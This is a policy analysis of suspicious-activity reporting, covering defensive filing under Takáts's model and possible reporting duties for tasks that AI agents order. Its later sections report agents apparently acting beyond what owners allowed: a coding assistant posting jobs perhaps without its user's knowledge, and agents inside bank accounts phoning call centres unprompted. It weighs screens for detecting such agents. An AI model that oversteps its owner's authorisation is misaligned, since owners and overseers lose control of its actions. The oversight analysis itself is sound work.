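GAO has closed both of its 2022 recommendations as implemented, after the Justice Department surveyed its agencies on what they could record and added more statistics to its second annual report. But GAO says only that the department "may be able to" provide further statistics in the future.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that agencies track convictions and forfeitures from their own investigations of illicit finance, but nobody has comprehensive figures for the whole government. GAO asked the Justice Department to lead work on a common method. In December 2024, officials were still drafting data-sharing agreements, and GAO listed the recommendation as open. The audit also found that FinCEN's user surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of 2 to 10 percent.

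In May 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that regards the Bank Secrecy Act as financial surveillance, accused FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding some of the data needed to evaluate the Act. The auditors' findings suggest that at least some of the data is missing because nobody recorded the outcomes. The United States has collected more than 47 million SARs since 1996 but has no reliable estimate of how many helped to solve a crime.

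### What thousands of reports show together

Reports that don't lead to a case can still be useful if analysts find patterns across thousands of them. A FinCEN analysis published in August 2026 shows how this works and where it can mislead.

FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) covers all 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 in which the filer ticked a box for human smuggling or used a search term that FinCEN had requested in a January 2023 alert. The reports involved about $4.9 billion. Money services businesses filed 97 percent of them, and the median amount in those filings was $3,560. A typical one might concern a man in Houston who sends $3,500 to someone in Ciudad Juárez, on the Mexican side of the border, and cannot show that they are related, which would be too little on its own for a detective to open a case.

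Together, the reports show where the money moves. FinCEN counted 5,891 reports naming someone with an address in Juárez, more than for any other Mexican city. In reports on money orders, the money most often came from Houston, Los Angeles and Dallas, and most often went to Juárez, Villahermosa and Tapachula. Filings fell by 62 percent in 2025, when illegal crossings of the southwest border also fell sharply. In about 4,500 reports, nearly 7 percent of those from money services businesses, the customer had admitted that the money was to help smuggle a friend or relative into the United States.

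Some of these patterns are weaker evidence about smuggling than they appear, because FinCEN's 2023 alert had told firms which signs to look for, and several of the most common reasons in the reports match its guidance. The most frequent, given in 57 percent of reports, was the lack of a verifiable family connection. The analysis cannot show how much this reflects smugglers' behavior and how much it reflects firms following the guidance. Three companies filed 86 percent of the reports from money services businesses, many in similar language, so a policy change at one of them could shift the national trend. FinCEN cautions that the totals may include duplicates, typing errors and lawful transactions. It mentions that the authorities broke up a Juárez-based smuggling group in February 2025, but does not claim that the reports led to this.

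The analysis also doesn't compare the reported transfers with ordinary ones. Many migrants lawfully send money to friends in the same cities, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how unusual the reported transfers are. The people named are mostly migrants from Latin America, and they bear much of the harm from any error.

Banks and credit unions filed only 3 percent of the reports, but these covered 61 percent of the money. A few reports of more than $100 million account for much of that, but the banks' and credit unions' smaller reports were also often more detailed than those from other filers. One institution described an account that received transfers from more than 30 people, with over 500 suspicious transactions worth about $68,000 between March and July 2023. The customer moved the money into savings and withdrew it in cash, in amounts below the reporting threshold. An investigator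 could start from that report alone. Reports with less detail have a greater need to be combined with others, and a firm that sees a customer only once can't provide much detail.

Freelancers and couriers would mostly write reports with little evidence in them, too. One request to photograph a substation is weak evidence of anything, but forty requests in a week, on five platforms, with the same wording and the same paying account, would deserve a look even if every freelancer had thought the job harmless. Reports that nobody will investigate one by one can therefore be worth collecting, provided that they share some fields that a computer can match. This doesn't justify collecting everything, since the forty requests would be harder to pick out among a million reports about harmless jobs.

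The fields also need to be ones that reporters use. FinCEN attaches a search term to many of its alerts, and in fiscal 2024 firms filed about 1,250 SARs in response to an alert on fraud with a pandemic tax credit. They filed only about 70 in response to a notice on fentanyl published that June, and 30 in response to one on Iranian-backed terrorism.

### What a new scheme should measure from the start

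Recording outcomes is easy to build into a reporting scheme at the start but, as the Justice Department has found, difficult to add later. The designers of a scheme for AI-directed work would first have to decide what counts as success. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2025) found that the agencies leading America's efforts against illicit finance often had not clearly defined their goals or collected the data to test whether they were meeting them. Convictions would be a poor goal for AI, because an owner who has lost control of an agent may have committed no crime. Whoever receives the reports could instead close each one as an authorised and harmless task, misuse by a person, loss of control by the owner, or undetermined. Reports that nobody opened would need a separate category.

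Every case file should list the reports that investigators used and state whether each one started the case, added new information or only turned up in a search. Both kinds of yield can then be calculated from the same records. The intake body should publish separate counts of original reports, follow-ups and corrections for each reporter. It should also count the distinct agents or accounts behind the reports, because a platform, a freelancer and a cloud company might all report the same task.

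The intake body could examine a random sample of the reports it had set aside, to see what it was missing. Some of the checking also has to look outside the reports. With the platforms' help, the intake body could check a random sample of tasks that nobody had reported. This would show how common odd-looking but innocent tasks are, a comparison missing from the American figures. It would also mean looking at the work of people whom nobody suspects, so the sample should be small and the records kept only briefly.

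Speed should be measured separately, and FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which is outside the SAR system, offers a model. The program helps victims of online fraud recover stolen money through financial intelligence units abroad. In fiscal 2025 victims reported losses of $362.6 million through it. Partner units froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. These results are easy to count because each request concerns a particular sum that somebody wants stopped. The equivalent measure for an AI agent would be the share of urgent reports in which somebody reached the owner, or stopped the task, before the agent finished.

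The intake body should also test its pattern analysis. Before warning platforms about a kind of task, it should record how many reports of that kind it receives and from whom. If the number rises after the warning, it can check a sample of the new reports to see whether platforms are finding more tasks that are dangerous or have only learned what to write on the form.

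## Why banks report too much, and what is being changed

A bank can face a large penalty for failing to report a launderer, but it loses little more than the time spent on the report if it reports an innocent customer. Filing mainly to avoid the penalty is called defensive filing.

In 2024 TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, after processing more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it in time. These figures come from *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), an account of FATF's latest evaluation of the United States in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The penalties covered many transactions, so they don't show the penalty for a single missed report. But if a report takes 21.41 hours, the highest estimate FinCEN has discussed, and staff time costs $100 an hour, the same money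 would have paid for about 1.4 million reports.

A fine can also bring further costs. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) notes that the settlement also required the firm to re-examine past transactions and undergo an independent review.

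A bank risks much less by reporting too much than by reporting too little, because the safe harbour blocks most lawsuits and regulators don't fine banks for suspecting the wrong person. Overreporting harms customers and leaves investigators with more reports to sort.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts worked out where this imbalance leads. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, a draft that became an IMF working paper in 2007 and a journal article in 2011, treats the bank as an honest informant that responds to costs. A transfer is either laundering or lawful, and events follow in order:

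1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal about the transfer, high or low, which is right more often than wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to report. It cannot pass on what it knows in full, so the state learns only whether there is a report.
3. The state decides how hard to investigate reported transfers and unreported ones. More effort gives it a better chance of finding the truth.
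4. If the state finds that an unreported transfer was laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a lawful transfer.

Takáts uses symbols, but invented numbers make the result easier to follow. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90 percent of the time. It gets a high signal for 90 laundering transfers and 990 lawful ones, so one in twelve of these 1,080 is laundering. It gets a low signal for the other 8,920, of which only 10 are laundering. Monitoring costs $5 a transfer and a report costs $100. The state uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering.

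A bank that doesn't monitor can expect one fine, because the state will uncover one of the 100 launderers' transfers. Monitoring everything and reporting the high signals costs $158,000 and cuts the expected number of fines to 0.1. This is worth doing only if the fine is at least $158,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $176,000.

The bank could also report the 8,920 transfers with low signals. Doing so would cost another $892,000 and remove the remaining 0.1 of a fine, so it pays once the fine exceeds $8.92 million. In general:

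lowest useful fine = (monitoring cost + cost of reporting high signals) ÷ (laundering with high signals × chance that the state uncovers it)

highest useful fine = cost of reporting low signals ÷ (laundering with low signals × chance that the state uncovers it)

Between the two limits, the state learns from a report that the bank saw something unusual. Above the upper limit, the bank reports everything, so a report carries no information. The state's best response is to investigate in proportion to the likelihood of laundering. In this example, selective reporting gives the state a 74 percent chance of uncovering each reported launderer, and it catches about 67 of the 100. If the bank reports everything, the chance drops to about 9 percent for each transfer, and the state catches about 9 launderers, as many as if the bank had reported nothing.

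Prosecutions therefore rise with fines up to a point and then fall. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, which legislators may find hard to accept. The state investigates harder when more is at stake, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine gives it the same incentive to report.

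Takáts's first remedy is lower fines, possibly with a fine-free period for banks that report well. His other main remedy is a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others harder to pick out, and a fee would give banks a reason to take that into account. The state could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive without taxing banks overall.

### What the model leaves out

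A real SAR names people and accounts, so a report that would be useless as a tip can still help when investigators search for someone they already suspect. The reports would therefore keep some value even if banks reported every customer. The model also treats each transfer separately and leaves out patterns that only show up across many reports.

The assumption that banks are honest matters even more. Takáts sets the bank's profit on a transfer at zero, so his bank has no reason to want a launderer's business. A real bank earns money from its customers and may prefer not to look closely at a profitable one. Large fines discourage this, and lowering them to improve reporting by honest banks would weaken the deterrent.

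Fines also work differently in practice than in the model. Regulators usually penalise a bank for weak procedures. Takáts acknowledges this in a footnote, but argues that the test of those procedures is whether the bank catches what later looks suspicious. A bank that can show careful procedures has some protection against a fine for one wrong decision not to report, which makes reporting everything less attractive than in the model.

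The model includes the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigation but leaves out the harm a mistaken report does to a customer, so it understates the harm of over-reporting. Regulators also don't know how accurate a bank's signal is or how much laundering there is, so nobody can calculate the right fine. In practice, the model is useful for showing whether a change in fines, costs or accuracy would lead a reporter to file more or fewer reports.

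### The evidence on defensive filing

Takáts compared his predictions with American figures. FinCEN began fining firms for neglecting SARs in 2002, and its annual fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

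Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN had fined anyone for neglecting SARs, so the timing fits the model only loosely. A broader count of fines and restitution for laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, which may explain some of the decline, but the attacks of September 2001 also changed what investigators worked on. The figures are consistent with the model, but they don't show that fines caused the fall.

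In 2005 FinCEN itself worried, in a passage that Takáts quotes, that banks had come to see filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN's view carries some weight because it reads the reports and talks to the banks, but it did not count how many reports were defensive. Counting them would be hard because a bank has no reason to admit on the form that it is filing out of fear. The legal standard is also low, so the "reason to suspect" test may require a bank to file a report that leads nowhere.

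The best evidence against the theory comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data on inspections and report quality to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

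This finding is evidence against the claim that any extra pressure produces useless reports, but it is consistent with Takáts's view that pressure improves reporting until fines pass the upper limit. Italian inspections may have left banks below that limit. American banks also seem to be some way from the extreme case. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, large banks filed on only about 4 percent of their alerts, so they were still screening out most of them. Over-reporting is probably a matter of degree, and worst in categories where banks believe an examiner will ask why they didn't file.

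### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Reports take time to write, which discourages banks from filing on weak suspicions. Language models could remove much of this restraint. Banks have used machine learning to flag transactions for years, but they turned to language models more recently, partly to cut costs, according to *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, an article in The Decoder. In 2025 officials from AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that receives suspicion reports and supervises the firms that file them, met several banks to urge more careful use of the technology. Industry sources said AUSTRAC had privately reprimanded one major bank.

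Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports, and warned that banks might be filing in bulk to avoid penalties. "The more data you've got, there's a problem of noise," she said. She also said banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, so her warning was about what might happen if they used AI to file more. The article gives no count of AI-written reports.

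The invented bank shows why a regulator would worry early. The table gives the two limits on the fine as reports get cheaper, assuming monitoring still costs $5 a transfer and the state still uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering.

| Accuracy of the bank's signal | Cost of a report | Lowest fine that makes the bank monitor | Fine above which it reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $176,000 | $8.9 million |
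| 90% | $10 | $68,000 | $892,000 |
| 90% | $1 | $57,000 | $89,000 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $56,000 | $45,000 |
| 95% | $0.50 | $53,000 | $94,000 |

A fine of $2 million works well when a report costs $100, but when the cost falls to $10, the same fine makes the bank report everything. When a report costs 50 cents and accuracy is 90 percent, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. In 2006, Takáts suggested that authorities might have to introduce or raise a reporting fee as technology made reports cheaper.

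AI could also have the opposite effect by making the bank's signal more accurate. Fewer launderers would then produce low signals, so the bank would risk less by leaving those signals unreported. In the last row, better accuracy restores a workable range even at 50 cents a report. Regulators should therefore care whether a bank is using AI to judge its customers better or only to write reports faster.

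### What American regulators have changed

FinCEN and the banking regulators issued answers to four common questions on October 9, 2025. The announcement quoted Treasury Under Secretary Hurley on the need to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). The answers corrected what many banks believed the regulations required, without changing the regulations themselves.

One response to over-reporting is guidance that cash deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. Hurley had complained about the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advises that banks can now adjust alerts that move a case towards a report because of the amount alone.

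Two of the answers are about customers a bank has already reported. Earlier guidance suggested filing a new report every 90 days while the activity continued, and many banks ran a separate manual review to check whether it was continuing. Neither the review nor the 90-day timetable is required. Marta Lind's bank could rely on its ordinary monitoring to detect any new deposits, if that monitoring was reasonably designed.

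Under the remaining answer, banks don't have to document a decision not to file. Regulators still encourage doing so, however, and Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* describes it as prudent. Such clarifications have limits, because a bank that fears a penalty will want a record of its reasons even if no rule requires one. The same fear may lead it to keep filing reports that aren't required. The filing totals published so far can't show whether banks have changed their habits, because FinCEN's fiscal year ended before the answers came out and the 2025 calendar year included less than three months after their release.

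In September 2026 the regulators issued a statement on what banks may ask and tell customers. A bank can ask about the source of funds or the purpose of a transaction, and can say that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal a SAR. Morrison Foerster notes that the law already allowed this. But banks that had kept quiet for fear of breaking the secrecy rule may now ask more questions, and an innocent answer that they can check would make a report unnecessary. In the model's terms, asking the customer makes the signal more accurate.

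The larger change is still only a proposal. FinCEN (2026) published a rule on April 10 that would "fundamentally reform" the programmes that banks, casinos, brokers, insurers and other firms must run against money laundering. It would judge a programme more by whether it is effective and gives useful results to law enforcement. The idea goes back to 2020, when FinCEN asked whether the definition of an effective programme should include providing the authorities with highly useful information. Many of the 111 comments supported the general aim, but firms also said that unclear or inconsistent examiners made it hard to decide where to put their resources. Congress soon addressed the subject in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which called for national priorities and more regular feedback to banks.

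Three banking regulators joined the April proposal, and the Federal Reserve published a matching one in July. Under these proposals, banks would put more resources into higher-risk customers, and supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected penalty for a single missed report while keeping a large one for a bank that doesn't monitor properly. But the proposed limits on enforcement would not cover failures to file SARs, and if that exception survives, banks would still have the fear that leads them to file defensively.

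FinCEN had not finalized the rule by autumn. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a sponsored seminar dated September 10, told banks to prepare "before a final rule is issued". Morrison Foerster's review of the third quarter, dated October 26, lists the Federal Reserve's proposal but no final version.

### The danger of easing the pressure

Banks may miss more crime if regulators press them less. The Italian study partly supports this worry, because inspections there led to good reports as well as poor ones, and fewer inspections might reduce both. Isolated failures are also hard to tell from systemic ones, because an examiner checks only a sample of a bank's decisions. One missed report may be a clerical slip or the only visible part of a failure like TD Bank's, and a supervisor who dismisses it too soon will not find out which.

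FATF published its evaluation of the United States in December 2026, while the government was trying to reduce the burden on banks. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026), an article in the trade publication Compliance Week, reported that FATF and two other international bodies had found American efforts against money laundering falling short. Yet the evaluation rated the country high or substantial on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, according to ABC Color. Its main complaints were that the owners of American companies are hard to identify and that lawyers, accountants and estate agents remain outside the full set of duties. These gaps concern who must report and what banks can find out, so they don't show that banks file too few reports. The difficulty of identifying owners does affect the quality of reports, since a bank that can't find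 out who owns a company has less information for judging the company's transfers.

The possibility of heavy penalties did not prevent TD Bank's monitoring failure, which might mean that penalties should be higher still. Or it might mean that the prospect of a fine years later does little to stop a bank's management from neglecting monitoring, in which case earlier and more frequent inspections would help more than larger fines.

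### Setting penalties, costs and feedback together

If the law required reports on AI-directed work, they would be cheap to produce from the start, because job platforms and AI developers already hold their records in digital form. Software could write a report on every doubtful task for a few cents. If the law also imposed a large fine for each task they failed to report, the sensible choice would be to report nearly everything. Legislators who fear serious harm from AI agents may be tempted to set such a fine.

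It would be better to start by fining companies for failing to run a reasonable check or for hiding what they knew, and to tolerate honest mistakes about individual tasks. A company that knowingly serves a dangerous customer for the money would still need a severe penalty, since Takáts's argument for small fines applies only to honest reporters. Penalties also work only if the authorities check some unreported tasks. If they never do, the expected cost of any fine is zero, and a company that cares only about cost will not monitor at all.

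To discourage excess reports, a company could be charged a few dollars for each one, or required to have a named employee confirm that they had read the task and explain in a sentence why it looked wrong. The second method would slow down bulk filing and improve the reports, though an employee who signs hundreds a day would soon stop reading them. Neither method should apply to freelancers. They have no monitoring system and would presumably not be fined for failing to report, so even a small fee could deter them.

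Feedback deserves as much attention as a fee or a lower fine, because it improves the reporter's judgement. In the invented example, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent did as much to make 50-cent reports workable as a modest fee would have. A platform that learns which of its reports were about harmless errands can stop sending that kind. American banks seldom get this information, and neither a fee nor a lower fine can replace it. The feedback would need some limits, since a dishonest company could use it to learn what the authorities overlook.

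These settings would have to change over time, because the cost of writing a report could fall by half in a year while a penalty fixed in a statute might stay the same for decades. A legislature could set the maximum penalty and let the authority adjust the fee and the required effort. The authority could then respond when a company's filings jumped with no matching rise in useful reports.

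## Deciding which AI-directed tasks should be reported

A bank files a SAR because it suspects a crime, but ordering work through an AI agent is legal and increasingly common. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, cite a July report in which the internet company Cloudflare said requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700 percent.

Much of the work that agents order is trivial. RentAHuman, a job marketplace that opened in February 2026, now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles and invites customers to let their agent pick the worker. In its first days, one account offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Another wanted someone to collect a registered package from a post office. Requiring a platform to report every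 such errand would be like requiring a bank to report every card payment.

### Four possible triggers

Suppose a job platform receives four orders. A sign-maker's agent asks for a photograph of a shop window, as the sign-maker wanted. A fraudster posts a job by hand that pays people to open email accounts and hand over the passwords. Another fraudster has an agent post the same job. An agent that has escaped its owner's control pays someone to collect a parcel. The table shows how four possible reporting triggers would apply to each order.

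| Trigger | Sign-maker's photograph | Fraud typed by a person | Fraud posted by an agent | Escaped agent's parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI direction | Reported needlessly | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| AI direction plus a harmful task | Left alone | Missed | Reported | Missed |
| Signs that no human is in charge | Reported needlessly if the agent works unattended | Missed | Reported if the agent works unattended | Reported if the signs show |
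| Harmful task, whoever orders it | Left alone | Reported | Reported | Missed |

A rule that every AI-directed task be reported could be applied without judgement, as with banks' currency transaction reports. But nearly all the reports would concern ordinary errands, such as making a sign. The information would be more useful if platforms kept it in their records for investigators to request.

Requiring reports only when an AI-directed task is also harmful would cut the number of reports sharply. The argument for singling out AI is that agents make it easy to recruit many helpers at once, so the same fraud can grow faster. However, a victim of identity theft is harmed just as much when the fraudster types the order himself, and a fraudster could avoid the reporting duty by doing so.

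The word "harmful" would also need a narrow definition. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports an audit of 779 RentAHuman tasks. Of the tasks labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75 percent involved physical action, compared with 45 percent of those labelled human. The agent-labelled tasks came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not hold elsewhere. Still, a rule that treated physical tasks as risky would catch most of what agents order on such a site.

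Reporting signs that no human is in charge would address uncontrolled agents, the danger that existing law covers least. It would miss most criminals who use agents, because a person chose those agents' goals. Platforms would also have trouble detecting these signs, because the text of an order rarely shows whether a human is in charge.

A duty to report harmful tasks, regardless of who orders them, is closest to the SAR. People ordered such work long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk, in about 30 percent of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com. A duty this broad would produce a flood of reports unless legislators limited it to a short list of serious harms. It would also miss an escaped AI agent whenever the task it ordered looked harmless.

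### What the RentAHuman study found

The main evidence on whether a platform could apply such triggers is a preprint by Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman opened, they collected all 303 job posts publicly visible on the platform. The median price was $25 per worker.

The site's servers mark each poster's account by how it connected. People appeared to have written 204 of the posts through the ordinary website, though software can also operate a web browser. Another 52 came through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send orders to another, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call these 99 API and MCP posts programmatic.

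A programmatic post doesn't prove that an AI decided anything, because a person can write a script or approve each order that an assistant drafts. The researchers therefore looked for three further signs of automation:

- Bursts of posts. Among programmatic posts, 41.8 percent of consecutive pairs came less than a minute apart, against 16.7 percent on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.
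- Reused templates. Comparing titles produced 55 groups of near-duplicates, some from a single account.
- Return addresses for software. Some posts told workers to send results to a web address that a program would read. One used an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense for a program but is useless to a worker.

Both researchers then separately labelled every post as relevant to security or not. They agreed on all but 24, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled those 24 by discussion and sorted the abusive posts into six classes.

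| Class of abuse | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Posing as another person in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photographing a place with location data attached |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1 |
| Soliciting login codes | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes |
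| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Finally, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules and ran them over the same 303 posts. The rules covered account-creation wording, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, requests for login codes, demands for secrecy or impersonation, large numbers of cheap jobs, and paid social media follows. Together they flagged 52 posts, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted all but one as abuse. They concluded that even basic screening, which the site was not doing at the time, would catch the worst posts.

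### How far to trust the screening result

The researchers labeled the posts before writing the rules, and present this as a protection against circular reasoning. This order kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but the researchers already knew which posts were abusive when they wrote the rules. The rules caught every abusive post in the set, but that is weak evidence that they would work on new posts. The rules also influenced the labels of two posts that one researcher had thought borderline, which the pair confirmed as abuse after the rules caught them. The researchers left obvious test posts and spam out of the count of false positives, although a working system would have to handle those too.

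The totals are inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 posts, perhaps only 33 of them distinct because two posts appear in two classes. But the rules flagged 51 posts that the researchers counted as abuse, so at least 16 belong to no class. The rule for large numbers of cheap jobs correctly flagged 34 posts, yet at most 30 of the classified posts could have triggered it, because none of the identity-proxy or login-code jobs was for more than one worker. Nobody can check whether the unclassified posts were harmful without knowing what work they involved.

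Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Seven of the twelve posts in the reconnaissance class asked workers to telephone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another post, labelled as relevant to security, asked someone to meet a person at a door in Barcelona at an exact time with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar have a reason for suspicion, since a worker sees only one step of a plan, and a harmless call can be part of a harmful plan. But most people would call these errands innocent, and the researchers might have agreed if an ordinary customer had ordered them.

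These doubts greatly affect the false-positive rate. The study reports the rate as under 2 percent (one false flag among 52) and as 0.3 percent (one among all 303 posts). The useful figure for judging a screen on a larger site is the share of harmless posts it flags, here one in 252, or 0.4 percent. If the eight doubtful posts were harmless, the rules wrongly flagged nine of 260, or 3.5 percent. Even if every label is right, one false flag in 252 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.01 to 2.2 percent.

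In YeckehZaare's audit, two coders and an adjudicator recorded what each listing from 31 May 2026 asked workers to prove, without seeing the results of hand-written keyword rules applied to the same listings. The rules found only 25 of the 241 listings that asked for proof of identity, or 10.4 percent. They also marked 169 listings as asking for proof of location, and the human reviewers rejected 120 of those. YeckehZaare was looking for requirements, not abuse, so the error rates don't carry over to rules for detecting abuse. But the comparison suggests that rules can look much more accurate when they are tested on the posts that inspired them. Crude rules are also easy to evade once posters know about them.

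The study's more basic limit is that it detects abuse but provides little evidence about autonomy. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only "suggestive" evidence of agents going beyond what their owners wanted, and no case of an outsider hijacking an agent. Their closest candidate for an unauthorised agent was an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, which posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without its user's knowledge. The jobs were harmless, so a reporting trigger based on harm would not have caught them.

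### Signs that nobody is in charge

Signs of automation do not distinguish an unauthorised agent from one following instructions. A shop owner who tells an agent to order forty photographs will produce a burst of near-identical posts. Bursts do not always come from software, either. In the RentAHuman data, 41 pairs of programmatic posts fell within a minute of each other, but so did 34 pairs of posts from the website. The researchers measured these gaps across each whole channel, so two strangers posting at about the same time would also count as a pair.

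In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) interpreted timing in the opposite way on another site, Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Many of its agents wake at fixed intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that regular posting points to an agent working alone and irregular posting to a person prompting it. He classified an account as autonomous if the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts was less than half the average gap, and as human-influenced if it was greater than the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and 29.9 percent fell between.

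Suppose an account posts 20 tasks at 28-second intervals, waits a day and posts 20 more. By the RentAHuman reasoning, this is clearly software, but it scores about 6 on Li's scale, far into the human range. Each method may work on the site it came from, but a platform that adopted either without testing it could report the wrong accounts.

Li had some independent support for his method. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But his test shows only whether a person was prompting the agent at the time, and someone may have set a regular schedule and approved everything the agent did on it. Promotional wording, which might also suggest human involvement, was no more common in irregular accounts than in regular ones, so it could not be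 used to confirm the timing results.

### Why rare cases swamp a screen

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a platform handles a million tasks, and 10 of them come from unauthorised agents. Its screen catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest, the rate from the RentAHuman study. The screen would then correctly flag 9 tasks and wrongly flag about 4,000, so only about one flag in 445 would be correct.

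The general relation is:

share of flags that are true = (bad tasks × share caught) ÷ (bad tasks × share caught + harmless tasks × false-positive rate)

For one flag in ten to be true, the screen could raise at most 81 false flags alongside the 9 true ones. Across a million harmless tasks, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.008 percent, or one-fiftieth of the original rate. A stricter screen usually misses more agents, so the platform probably could not reach that rate and still catch nine in ten.

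FinCEN estimates that it takes 20 minutes to decide whether a case warrants a report. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 1,300 hours to go through the 4,009 flags, or nearly four working weeks for each unauthorised agent found.

The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often unauthorised agents order work. If it were 1,000 in a million, nearly one flag in five would be correct. The RentAHuman rules looked so accurate because one post in six was abusive by the researchers' labels, so correct flags far outnumbered false ones. Harmful tasks would probably be rarer on an established platform, but even at 1 percent of tasks, about seven flags in ten would be correct at the same error rates. A screen for harmful tasks can therefore be useful at error rates that would make a screen for unauthorised agents useless.

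### Agents in bank accounts

American banks had a similar problem in October 2026. Mills (2026) said in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, that banks were finding third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts and that many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed the agent's actions. One executive said it was hard to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue. Some agents had telephoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions.

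The alarm is somewhat overstated. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that in many cases customers had given an agent their password, against the bank's rules. Her example of unapproved behaviour was an agent that phoned a bank to complain before consulting the account holder. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said most of the activity came from agents that users had authorised, and that it was "in no way" a cyberattack.

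The word "unauthorised" causes part of the confusion. A bank may mean that it hasn't approved the agent, while a customer may mean that the agent did something she never asked for. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* adds that letting an agent into an account differs from approving everything it then does. A customer who asks an agent to review her spending has let it into her account but hasn't agreed to a transfer.

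The banks cannot see this difference because an agent with the customer's password looks like the customer. According to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, it has the same permissions as the customer and leaves no separate trail. Some assistants connect in a more controlled way. Meta's Muse, for example, uses a data-sharing service such as Plaid, though Mother Jones notes that many users give Plaid their bank login as well.

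Most of the banks responded by shutting agents out. JPMorgan and Citigroup refuse to let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and the broker Charles Schwab says it blocks attempts to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. Large Canadian banks including RBC, TD and BMO have followed, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). A blanket ban avoids the base-rate problem because the bank no longer has to decide which agents are obedient, but a marketplace that exists to serve agents can't ban them.

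From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's revised terms treat every transaction that an AI agent starts as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan has drafted similar wording for January 2027. This settles who bears a loss, but it would be a bad definition for a reporting duty. Under it, nothing an agent did through a customer's login would count as unauthorised, so the reports would omit cases in which she had lost control of the agent. The duty should define authorisation by what the owner actually allowed.

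### What a verifiable identity would change

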